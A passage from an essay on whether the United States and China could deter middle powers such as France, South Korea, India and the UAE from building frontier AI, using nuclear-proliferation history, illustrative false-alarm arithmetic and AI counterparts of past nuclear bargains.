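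China can also apply pressure through trade. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China restricted group tours and closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. The dispute cost South Korean businesses billions of dollars. South Korea kept the system but said in 2017 that it was not considering any more batteries. A Chinese threat against a South Korean AI project might similarly limit the project without ending it.

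Sabotage that nobody can trace may not deter a middle power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning knowing who carried out an attack, because the general risk of sabotage is enough to deter. That may be true of American and Chinese laboratories, which expect the other side to hack them. But a first-time team in India whose training run kept failing might blame its own engineers and try again. To change the Indian government's mind, someone would have to tell it that the failures were sabotage, and then the attack would no longer be secret.

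### South Korea and Taiwan give up their bombs

The United States stopped nuclear weapons programmes in two friendly countries without attacking either. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. American officials became suspicious in 1974 and warned Seoul that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger American loans for a nuclear power station and, eventually, the whole security relationship.

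South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the plant early in 1976. Some weapons research continued, helped by President Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979. Park died that year, and his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, shut down most of the research while trying to win American support for his new government.

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 test. It bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. American officials grew worried when inspectors found irregularities in the 1970s. Taiwan's government promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but work towards a weapon later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor and take apart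 its reprocessing equipment.

These threats were easy to believe because Washington could carry them out by withholding a loan, fuel or weapons, without using force. Neither government could find another protector. Taiwan got around half its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1980s and relied on American nuclear fuel. The United States also had good information, in Taiwan's case from a scientist inside the programme.

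But neither government gave up for good the first time. Each tested how much it could do quietly, and Washington had to keep checking for more than a decade. Carrying out the threat to withdraw protection would also give the country a stronger reason to want the bomb, so the threat works best if it is never carried out. President Carter's plan to withdraw troops had this effect even though he did not intend it as a punishment.

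South Korea still depends on American protection, so the United States could probably stop a frontier AI project there if it cared enough. But it would have to choose its threat carefully. Cutting off access to American models could backfire, as it did in 2026. A threat to reduce military cooperation would frighten South Korea more, but it would also do more damage to American interests in Asia.

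Washington has much less of this leverage over France, which built its own nuclear force, and over India, which has no American guarantee to lose. The Emirates depend on the United States for chips, operators and much of their defence. China protects none of the four, so it would have to threaten new harm, which is usually harder to make convincing.

### Safety for a state that refrains

The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if the person expects to be safe standing still. China's nuclear programme shows what can happen when a state lacks that expectation. Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. American nuclear deployments on Taiwan during a second crisis in 1958 reinforced his belief that the decision had been right.

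Hendrycks and Khoja argue that assurance between rivals is unlikely to work because states cannot trust one another not to use superintelligence against them. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China share more information, make their societies harder to harm, and formally promise not to sabotage each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience that would not require slowing American progress. These measures could make war less likely, but a promise between the United States and China would not protect South Korea from either of them.

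In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. It could send costly signals, such as public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. Or it could make abuse very difficult, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee". One of their proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how American models behave.

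Two problems make such promises hard to believe. A penalty that seems large now may look trivial to a country that has since become far more powerful. People and their aims also change, so a sincere promise from one government may mean little under the next. Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. Given that uncertainty, some reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

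Their paper is about adversaries, but the same two problems affect allies. If advanced AI helped the United States make its own memory chips, for example, South Korea would lose its leverage just when it most needed the United States to keep its promises.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers supplying chips in return for access to American AI could, at a later stage, demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. This would reverse MAIM, with the weaker states threatening the leader. It would solve the problem of trust if it worked, but no American government is likely to accept it, and hackers could seize the switches, which would be a serious danger.

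Of the four countries, the Emirates would lose least by refraining, since they could still host American data centres and buy access to models. South Korea would keep its American protection and France its nuclear weapons, but both would still depend on American AI. India has more to fear, because it would face a Chinese military with better AI and has no American promise of help. If China made the threat, complying would mean giving up a defence against the country India most wants to defend itself against.

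The entrant may also need to offer reassurance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is especially likely if a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. A middle power can make that promise credible more easily than a superpower can, because it has less power to abuse.

### Which entrants the argument covers

The table gives a judgement for each country, assuming a project that approaches the frontier and remains under national control.

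| Entrant | American threat | Chinese threat |
|---|---|---|
| France | Fails: Washington would see little danger and would not pay the price of an attack | Fails: Beijing would see little danger and would risk war with NATO |
| South Korea | Works if Washington becomes alarmed enough to put protection at risk | Mostly fails: trade pressure may limit the project, but an attack risks war with the United States |
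| India | Fails: Washington would not pay the price, and refraining leaves India exposed to China | Fails: Beijing may be alarmed, but India would not feel safe if it gave in |
| United Arab Emirates | Works: American operators can see and stop much of the work | Fails: an attack would hit American-run sites |

The argument therefore holds best where the entrant depends heavily on the power making the threat. Washington would then threaten to withhold protection, chips or services, and MAIM's sabotage and missile strikes would play little part. Deterring independent states such as France and India would require a threat of force, but a great power is least likely to carry out such a threat against them.

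A clear danger that a project was about to escape human control would change this judgement. Washington might accept consequences that it would not accept over an ordinary French model, and Beijing might agree with it. French leaders would also have their own reasons to stop, since they would be among the first in danger. The case would be hardest if a government considered its project safe and foreign experts did not, because the government would see any threat as an attempt to keep it dependent.

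## Whether threats still work when there are many entrants

A threat that would stop a lone South Korean project might fail if France, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were also training frontier models that year. With more states, there are more relationships in which one side could misjudge the other. Washington and Beijing would also have more projects to watch and perhaps disable, with the same spies and hackers as before. An entrant that becomes good at AI will probably become good at hacking too, and could then make threats of its own.

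One of these problems could arise without the others. If the five entrants had no means of sabotage, for example, the great powers would still have five more projects to watch.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

*Implications of Nuclear Proliferation*, O'Shei's paper for a 1975–76 State Department seminar, described the risk from more nuclear states as a problem of "simple probability". It repeated a comparison in which two nuclear states play chess, four play bridge, five play poker, and a larger number play Russian roulette.

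A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form one pair and seven form 21. If the seven are the United States, China and five entrants, one pair consists of the two great powers, ten consist of a great power and an entrant, and ten consist of two entrants.

If each of seven states judges the other six, they make 42 judgements. Suppose each judgement has a 1 per cent chance a year of being a false alarm, in which one state wrongly decides that another's project is dangerous. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^42, or about 34 per cent.

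| Who watches whom | Judgements | At least one false alarm in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states watch each other | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| Two great powers watch each other and five entrants | 12 | 11% | 70% |
| All seven states watch one another | 42 | 34% | 99% |

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. A false alarm would also not necessarily lead to an attack. If one in ten led to sabotage, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack among seven states would be about 4 per cent. For any low error rate, each judgement among seven states would have to be wrong only about one twenty-first as often as in a pair for the group to be as safe.

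Errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a large chip order or a sudden silence from a laboratory misleads either all six governments watching a country or none of them. There are then seven chances of error a year instead of 42, and the yearly chance of a false alarm falls from 34 per cent to about 7. The average number of mistaken judgements stays the same, but each false alarm now involves six governments at once. They might jointly press the country for an inspection, or several might attack it. Errors can also spread, because sabotage of one project would make every other government more suspicious.

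Many of the 21 pairs are friendly. In *Bipolarity and War*, a study of major-power wars between 1815 and 1965, Wayman proposes that war becomes more likely as more pairs of states pass a critical level of hostility. France and South Korea are far below that level. If only three pairs were seriously suspicious, such as the United States and China, China and India, and China and South Korea, only six judgements would matter, and the yearly chance would fall to about 6 per cent. That figure leaves out the fear of a loss of control, which can alarm even allies and would make more pairs matter.

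### The same deterrers, more projects

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, thought that having more powers could make the world safer. With two states, each can give the other its full attention, but with seven, a state that divides its attention evenly can give each of the others only about 17 per cent. If a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two fight, adding states should reduce conflict. In their model, even systems with many powers destroyed themselves in the long run, but Deutsch and Singer hoped that adding powers would buy time.

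Wayman recounts that Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who preferred a world of two great powers, answered that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Miscalculation is the more serious worry for AI, because it takes close study to distinguish a bid for dominance from a commercial service. A distracted great power is less likely to attack any particular entrant on purpose, but its threats are weaker and it makes more mistakes.

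The number of entrants might not matter if each dispute were separate. Zagare (2023) considers a state facing two challengers and concludes that, if they act independently, whatever deters the one that is harder to deter will also deter the other. This holds as long as carrying out one threat does not use up the means of carrying out another.

Suppose a great power faces five potential entrants but can run only two sabotage campaigns at a time. Each entrant has the project from the earlier example, which costs 10 units and yields 30, and gives it up once the chance of sabotage passes two-thirds. If only one or two go ahead, each can expect sabotage and would do better to stop. If all five go ahead, each faces a 40 per cent chance of sabotage, and its expected gain is 18 − 10 = 8 units. Each entrant will therefore hold back if it expects the others to hold back, and go ahead if it expects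 them all to go ahead, so the same capacity for sabotage can deter all five or none.

The great power could improve its position by announcing the order in which it would attack. The two states at the top of the list would give up, which would move the next two to the top, and so on until all five had stopped. This works in theory, but Washington would have to publish a list of friendly countries in the order it meant to sabotage them, and every government would have to trust that those above it would give in. Each attack may also leave the great power with fewer ways to attack again, because the victim can fix the flaw that let the hackers in and tell others about it.

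### When any rival may act

Under MAIM, any rival may disable a project, so a builder that faces six rivals rather than one has to satisfy the most fearful of those that can do real damage.

If each rival's tolerance is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of AI capability from 0 to 100, independently of the others, one rival would on average tolerate a project up to 50. Among six rivals, the lowest tolerance would average about 14. The lowest tolerance falls because a builder facing more rivals is more likely to face a fearful one, even if no government has become more fearful.

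Having more rivals can strengthen restraint, because a government would have to outwit China, India and every other rival as well as the United States. If each rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling the project, one rival is not enough to deter the entrant in the earlier example, but six together have an 88 per cent chance of disabling it.

However, rivals may leave sabotage to one another. Waltz observes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that with several great powers, it is unclear who should deal with a danger, so each has less reason to respond. Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the harm to a rival from carrying out sabotage is half as large as its benefit from stopping the project, and all rivals benefit whoever acts. A single rival will act. With several identical rivals, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there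 is a 50 per cent chance that none of the others will act. With two rivals, this means that each acts half the time and the project is stopped 75 per cent of the time. With six, each acts 13 per cent of the time and the project is stopped 56 per cent of the time, which is too low to deter the entrant.

Having more potential saboteurs strengthens deterrence if each state decides independently, but weakens it if each waits for another to take on the burden. A frightened government is the least likely to wait. The result may be the worst combination, in which most states do too little and one state attacks because it has the most alarming intelligence, which could be wrong.

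Victims can also misjudge whether they were attacked and by whom. Waltz thought a nuclear-armed Libya would have to behave cautiously, because another country might blame it for someone else's anonymous attack. The same uncertainty could start a conflict over AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers cannot easily predict how a training run will turn out, which helps hackers hide sabotage. It can also lead a government to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. If seven countries were competing instead of two, that government would have six suspects instead of one and might retaliate against the wrong country.

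States could reduce this danger by agreeing that nobody would act until two governments had separately reached the same conclusion. If each observer has a 1 per cent error rate and errors are independent, the yearly chance that two observers are wrong about the same project is about 1 per cent across all seven states, compared with 34 per cent for at least one false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches as one way to make MAIM more stable, and these could require keys from two governments. But most of the benefit would disappear if both governments relied on the same faulty report, and a frightened state might not wait for a second opinion.

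The number of states able to make threats could also shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a frontier project may eventually have so many AI systems repairing faults that even well-funded hackers cannot disable it. If other sabotage also failed, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat. Fewer governments could then stop a project, but a false alarm would be much more likely to start a war.

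### Whether more nuclear states mean more war

Waltz's 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. Scott Sagan responded in a book he and Waltz wrote together under the same title. Their disagreement is relevant to AI because some of Waltz's premises require a state to be able to strike back after an attack, which an AI project cannot do.

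The central premise of nuclear deterrence is that states avoid even a small risk of enormous damage, so the possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter them. Sagan replies that governments may intend to behave rationally but act through large organisations, which follow routines and protect their own interests.

Waltz's premise depends entirely on retaliation, and a state cannot retaliate with a data centre. France or India could respond with other forces, including nuclear ones, but it is doubtful that they would do so over a failed training run. Waltz also says that states act carelessly when they expect to suffer little from a conflict, as Britain and France did before the Crimean War. Deniable sabotage seems likely to bring the attacker little harm, so by Waltz's reasoning we should expect more of it.

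Waltz argues that small nuclear forces can survive an attack. A new nuclear state might hide ten real weapons among ten dummies, and no enemy could be sure of destroying them all. Sagan doubts that armed forces will do what is needed to protect their weapons. In the 1950s the US Air Force planned to send its bombers to overseas bases during a crisis, though a surprise attack could have destroyed those bases. It resisted changing the plan until civilian analysts at RAND appealed to the superiors of the officers in charge. Navy leaders did not want missile submarines, which later became the part of the American arsenal least vulnerable to attack.

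Deterrence assumes that a state can still retaliate after being attacked. This assumption fails for AI even if every government is competent, because a hidden copy of the weights preserves the model but doesn't give its owner a way to hurt the attacker.

A further premise is that preventive attacks will remain rare. Waltz argues that an early attack on a nuclear programme achieves little because the victim can start again, while a late one risks a nuclear reply. Sagan points out that senior American officers repeatedly favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of a coming "national crisis" and wanted the country to be ready for general war before the Soviet Union could destroy it. Civilian presidents refused, and Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined Soviet Union after winning.

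Only the argument about the risk of a nuclear reply depends on retaliation. The argument about early attacks also applies to AI, since a country can rebuild, though replacing the chips may cost billions. But while a nuclear programme becomes safer from attack once it has produced a few weapons, an AI project never reaches that point, because each new model gives rivals a new reason to attack before it is finished. Sagan's argument about organisations applies too, since a hacking agency could lobby for preventive sabotage just as generals lobbied for preventive war. Civilian leaders might also approve sabotage more readily than war, because they would not expect to have to govern a ruined country afterwards.

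Waltz and Sagan also disagree about accidents. Waltz expects new nuclear states to handle their weapons carefully, partly because an accidental launch would bring retaliation, while Sagan expects organisations to learn mainly from failures. An AI developer has its own reason to be careful, because losing control of its AI would endanger its own country first. Fear of retaliation adds little to that reason.

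One of Waltz's premises applies fairly well to AI. He did not want more great powers, and he thought new nuclear states would be too weak to disturb the balance between the existing two. Most AI computing power is likewise in the United States and China. Waltz also assumed that nuclear weapons would spread slowly. Kincade calculated that, by 1995, a new nuclear power had appeared every seven years on average. But several countries could get close to the AI frontier in a single year if a good method leaked.

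Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. As with false alarms, at least one failure becomes more likely as the number of chances grows. The point is weaker for AI because one mistaken act of sabotage would probably do far less harm than one nuclear war. The greater danger is that repeated sabotage eventually escalates.

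### Distance from the frontier

A more hopeful view of a crowded field is that no single entrant is likely to dominate. Wayman offers some historical support. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when the major powers had gathered into two hostile blocs. States outside the blocs could mediate. The pattern did not hold in the nineteenth century, and correlations from so few major powers are weak evidence. The hopeful view also assumes that the entrants stay well behind.

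Suppose five states are each two years behind the frontier. They are too far behind to dominate the United States or China. American and Chinese developers also faced similar risks of misuse and accidents two years earlier, so they have had time to prepare. The United States therefore has little reason to threaten any of the five, and five such states are not much more alarming than one.

One of the five entrants would count as a third superpower for the purposes of deterrence if it were only three months behind. If an American developer delayed its next model by two months for safety tests, a state two years behind would still be 22 months behind, but this one would be within a month of the lead. It could also sell its model to whichever great power was losing. Spies and hackers would turn to it and away from the other four, although those projects had not changed.

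*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between two states and gives a similar result. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. The pressure on both to race is greatest when they are level. Under the paper's equations, with a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty, a state that is level with a racing rival pauses only if it thinks the loss from losing control would be more than about 2.2 times the gain from winning. A leader whose rival would have less than a 16 per cent chance of winning at equal effort pauses even if it thinks losing control is no worse than losing the race. The rival may still race, so an entrant that is far behind can still cause an accident. The model leaves out sabotage and third states, though Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would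 narrow the conditions under which states pause.

Other governments can only estimate how far behind an entrant is. Suppose their estimates have a standard deviation of nine months, and a great power raises the alarm whenever an entrant appears to be three months behind or less. It will raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time for a state that is two years behind, and about 16 per cent of the time for one that is one year behind. If two great powers each make one independent estimate a year of five entrants, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 9 per cent when all five are two years behind, and 82 per cent when all five are one year behind. A single entrant one year behind creates a 29 per cent chance of a false alarm, which is higher than the chance from five entrants two years behind.

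These figures are also invented, but they suggest that how far entrants lag behind can matter more than how many there are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly predicts that threats of sabotage will be more stable if states can see what others are doing and each would need a long time to build something dangerous. A two-year lag provides some of that time.

If the United States and China agreed to pause for a year and the five entrants did not, all five would go from two years behind to one. The great powers, which had been able to ignore them, would then have to decide whether to bring them into the agreement or threaten them.

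## When great powers accept an outsider's programme

Great powers have sometimes accommodated a new nuclear state, meaning that they agreed to live with its programme, usually in return for limits on it. Accommodation differs from failing to stop a programme. Washington failed to stop North Korea's bomb but has never accepted it and keeps sanctions in place. Accommodation also differs from active help that strengthens a programme, such as the American sale of Polaris missiles to Britain. The line between accepting and helping can blur, as it did with France.

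### Israel

American officials in the early 1960s feared that an Israeli bomb would make Israel harsher towards its neighbours and push Arab governments towards the Soviet Union. President Kennedy first responded by pressing for inspections of the reactor at Dimona. In July 1963, days after Levi Eshkol became prime minister, Kennedy warned him that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor. According to the National Security Archive, Eshkol took about seven weeks to agree to regular visits and avoided committing to the two a year that Kennedy wanted.

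American teams visited Israel six times between 1964 and 1969, while it built its bomb. The last team could not carry out a full inspection, and its members thought their own government was unwilling to back one.

The next attempt came in November 1968, when the Pentagon official Paul Warnke tried to link the sale of Phantom jets to Israel with its signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that meant not testing or acknowledging a weapon, whereas Warnke thought it meant not having the parts for one. The sale went through, and each government kept its own definition.

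In 1969 most senior officials in the new Nixon administration wanted to press Israel harder, and some wanted to hold back the jets. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, worried that Israel was more likely than almost any other country to use its weapons (*Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, History News Network). But he also wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Burr and Cohen (2014) show that Nixon overruled the officials and refused to use the jets as leverage.

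Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced. Later documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a nuclear weapon. Nixon then stopped pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ended the American visits to the Dimona reactor.

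Washington got Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons, which gave Arab governments less reason to build their own. In return, Washington gave up its best means of checking what Israel was building. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but it had its own reasons to keep quiet, so we can't credit the bargain with all of that silence.

### France

France had already tested a bomb in 1960, so the United States could only try to slow the growth of the French arsenal. American officials feared that the arsenal would start an arms race in Western Europe and lead West Germany to want its own. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred information, equipment sales and joint research that would significantly help French nuclear forces.

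In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, partly because the United States had refused to allow the sale to France of powerful computers for designing weapons. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history of the programme, describes it as part of de Gaulle's wider pursuit of independence.

Nixon reversed the policy in 1970, after meeting President Pompidou. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes American help with French missile reliability and weapons safety. American law restricted the sharing of bomb designs, so the two sides discussed "negative guidance", in which French scientists would describe their plans and Americans would tell them which ones were wrong. Former officials later said that the French received it, though the released documents don't show when.

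The United States helped the French programme as well as accommodating it, and most of the limits applied to the help. At first the Americans would help France improve its existing missiles but would not assist with new ones. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* extended the assistance to new missiles in 1975, but excluded information that would help France aim several warheads from one missile at separate targets.

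In return, Washington hoped for a stronger counterweight to the Soviet Union and closer cooperation from France. American officials also learned about the French arsenal from the safety talks. But French cooperation had limits. In March 1976, Foreign Minister Jean Sauvagnargues dismissed American objections to France selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant as "tendentious", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*.

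That spring the French bomb programme wanted an American CDC-7600, one of the fastest computers of the time. Kissinger recommended the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that refusal would offend France and slow its programme only somewhat, and that French scientists might manage by combining several weaker American computers. A few months earlier, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the United States could get much in return for one computer. They thought France was very unlikely to sign a test ban treaty to get it.

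### Pakistan

American officials feared that Pakistan's nuclear programme would start an arms race with India and spread nuclear technology to other countries. In 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid after discovering Pakistan's enrichment plant. It also asked other donor governments to apply pressure, with little success.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Reagan administration obtained a waiver of the law that had stopped aid to Pakistan. Asia News Network's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* puts the new aid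 package at $3.2 billion over six years.

In December 1982 President Reagan told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, break international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. In a 1984 letter, Reagan added a limit of 5 per cent on uranium enrichment, which is enough for power stations but not for bombs. Burr (2015) recounts in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* that Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to cut off aid. Reagan's letter did not include that threat, and Zia's reply did not mention the 5 per cent limit.

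By 1986 Adelman was telling the White House that Zia had "lied to us again" about enrichment. The aid continued until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, when President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no bomb. The timing suggests that Pakistan kept its aid more because of the war than because of its promises.

The United States got its supply route, and Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998. But Pakistan built the bomb, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold Pakistani enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network began dealing with Iran in 1987, while Pakistan was still receiving American aid.

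### India

Washington reacted mildly to India's 1974 nuclear test, but the 1978 law that cut off Argentina's nuclear fuel also applied to India. American officials still looked for exceptions. *Carter Admin Told Pakistan It Knew About Its Enrichment Program; Discussed Weapons* (1979) describes State Department efforts to get another fuel shipment approved for India's Tarapur power station. France later took over the supply.

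India tested five more devices in May 1998. President Clinton imposed sanctions and asked India to sign a test ban, stop making bomb material and restrain its missile programme. India conceded little beyond a voluntary pause in testing and tighter export controls. The United States lifted most of the sanctions by late 2001.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a civil nuclear agreement. India would separate its civil and military plants, put 14 of its 22 reactors, built or under construction, under permanent international inspection, and continue its pause in nuclear testing. In exchange it could buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, approved an exception in September 2008, after China and several smaller members hesitated. Congress gave final approval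 weeks later.

Bush wanted a partner that could balance China, and relations with India did become much closer. American companies got less than they had hoped, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to liability for accidents. Unlike France, India received no acknowledged help with weapons, but critics pointed out that imported fuel for civil reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs.

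### When great powers accommodate

In all four cases, stopping the programme would have been hard. By 1969 Washington could probably have stopped Israel only through a direct confrontation, if at all, and no realistic sanction would have made France or India disarm. Washington did make South Korea and Taiwan stop, although they were useful allies too, because their programmes were at an early stage and both depended on American protection.

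The accommodated state was also useful against a bigger rival, which was the Soviet Union for most of this history and China in India's case. A 1981 State Department review made the distinction almost explicit by recommending closer security ties to persuade friendly states near the nuclear threshold to hold back, and "more negative methods of dissuasion" for countries on bad terms with Washington.

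Limits also helped, particularly those a state could not break unnoticed. Pakistan kept its promise not to test, which earthquake sensors could check, for well over a decade, but it broke the limit on enrichment, which only spies could check. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that the United States first tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting the bomb, and turned to preventing tests and further weapons work when that failed. An untested bomb also alarms other countries less. Miller points out that it brings uncertain prestige, stays off other countries' public agendas, and leaves doubt about whether a country of that size can build one.

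Iraq met few of these conditions. In the 1980s Washington found it useful against Iran, but Iraq hid its weapons work, and its usefulness ended when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After the Gulf War, inspectors dismantled its programme before it had produced a bomb. Libya was neither useful nor close to building a bomb. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, much of its enrichment equipment was still in crates. The United States then restored relations with Libya, whereas Israel had won acceptance while keeping its programme.

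Iran is a harder case because it was no use to Washington against a greater rival. Even so, in 2015 it reached an agreement that let it keep enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent and gave it relief from sanctions in return for strict limits and inspections. Usefulness therefore isn't strictly necessary. But President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, so usefulness may matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one.

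The cases are few, and the conditions are hard to separate. For example, American officials were more willing to call a programme unstoppable when it belonged to a friendly country.

### Whether accommodation rewards defiance

Germany and Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the right to build a bomb. India stayed out, built one, and eventually got much of the civil nuclear trade that the treaty offers its members. Pakistan then asked for a similar agreement. The United States refused, but China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a state that holds out long enough will be accepted as a nuclear power if a great power needs its cooperation.

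Suppose a great power loses 10 units by continuing sanctions that achieve nothing against an entrant. If dropping them raises the chance that each of five other states will enter by 10 percentage points, and the great power would lose 30 units from each entry, its expected loss from dropping them is 5 × 0.1 × 30 = 15 units. That is more than 10, so it should keep the sanctions. If the chance rises by only 5 points, the expected loss is 7.5 units and accommodation is better.

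Secrecy can reduce the effect on other countries. The White House kept its help to France quiet, probably in part because other allies might have asked for the same. But legislatures have difficulty checking a secret bargain. In 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

Defenders of accommodation say it preserved limits and influence that sanctions alone would have lost. Bell (2023) counts among the successes of American policy the deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals hidden. The 1990 cut-off of American aid to Pakistan gives this view some support, because it left Washington with less to take away when it tried and failed to talk Pakistan out of testing in 1998. But India had tested two weeks earlier, and Pakistan might have followed even with American aid at stake.

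Calling these cases successes also sets a low standard, because Washington had first wanted these countries to have no bombs. Accommodation was probably the best remaining choice with Israel by 1969 and with India by 2005. The case for it is weakest with Pakistan, where Reagan set limits, learned that Zia was breaking them, and kept sending aid, which taught Zia that the limits were negotiable.

### AI counterparts of the nuclear bargains

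If France or South Korea came close to the AI frontier and Washington decided to accept its programme, the two governments would need to agree on limits. Each of the nuclear limits has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear limit | AI counterpart | Would outsiders notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No test or declaration (Israel) | No release or public demonstration of a frontier model | Yes, almost at once |
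| No transfer of technology (Pakistan) | No publishing or selling of model weights | Yes if published, perhaps not if sold secretly |
| Enrichment below 5 per cent (Pakistan) | No training run above an agreed size | Probably only with monitoring inside data centres |
| Inspection of civil plants (India) | Inspection of commercial data centres, with military ones exempt | Only at the inspected sites |

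An unreleased model is the closest match to an undeclared nuclear weapon, but a great power would gain much less by accepting one in return for silence. Israel's weapons can deter its enemies while they sit in storage, whereas a state could use a secret model every day to break into foreign networks, analyse intelligence and do AI research. Silence would limit the state's prestige and discourage imitation, but it would hardly limit what the state could do.

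Silence would also be easy for an Israeli intelligence agency to accept but unworkable for a South Korean company that wants customers. It would keep outside experts from testing the model for dangerous behaviour. A great power that fears an accident should instead ask the entrant to declare its model and let foreign testers examine it before release, which is the opposite of the Nixon-Meir understanding.

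Separating civil from military computing is more promising and has been tried on a small scale. In the 1980s India bought an American Cray supercomputer to forecast monsoons. *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts that Indian engineers who wanted to use it for combat aircraft and missiles were turned away. Guarding one machine with a known group of users is fairly easy, but a modern data centre may have thousands of remote customers, and someone could copy a model from an inspected site to a military one within hours.

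The objection about Indian uranium also applies to chips. Suppose India has 50,000 chips and uses 30,000 for civil work and 20,000 for a military project. If Washington sells it another 30,000 for inspected civil data centres, India can move the old civil chips to the military project, which would then have 50,000 chips without anyone misusing an American one. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover all of India's chips, which India would probably refuse, as it refused to open all of its reactors to inspection.

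The French safety talks are a better model for an entrant that Washington trusts. American engineers could help Mistral protect its weights from theft and could share methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, without explaining how to train a stronger model. They would also learn how advanced Mistral was. But some safety methods also make a model more useful, so officials would have to decide case by case what to share.

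Kissinger's argument for selling France the CDC-7600 computer is weaker when applied to AI. France would have remained a nuclear power without it, but the AI frontier keeps moving, so denial matters however advanced a programme is. A great power therefore keeps leverage over an entrant it has accepted, and the entrant has reason to doubt that the acceptance will last.

The 2008 exception that allowed nuclear trade with India needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China. The United States could accept an Indian frontier AI model without China's consent, but that decision would not bind China, which might still try to sabotage the model.

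### The Gulf agreements as accommodation

The American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2025 look like accommodation in some respects. Washington first limited chip sales because it feared the chips would end up serving China, then settled for security conditions, investment and, from the Emirates, help in a war.

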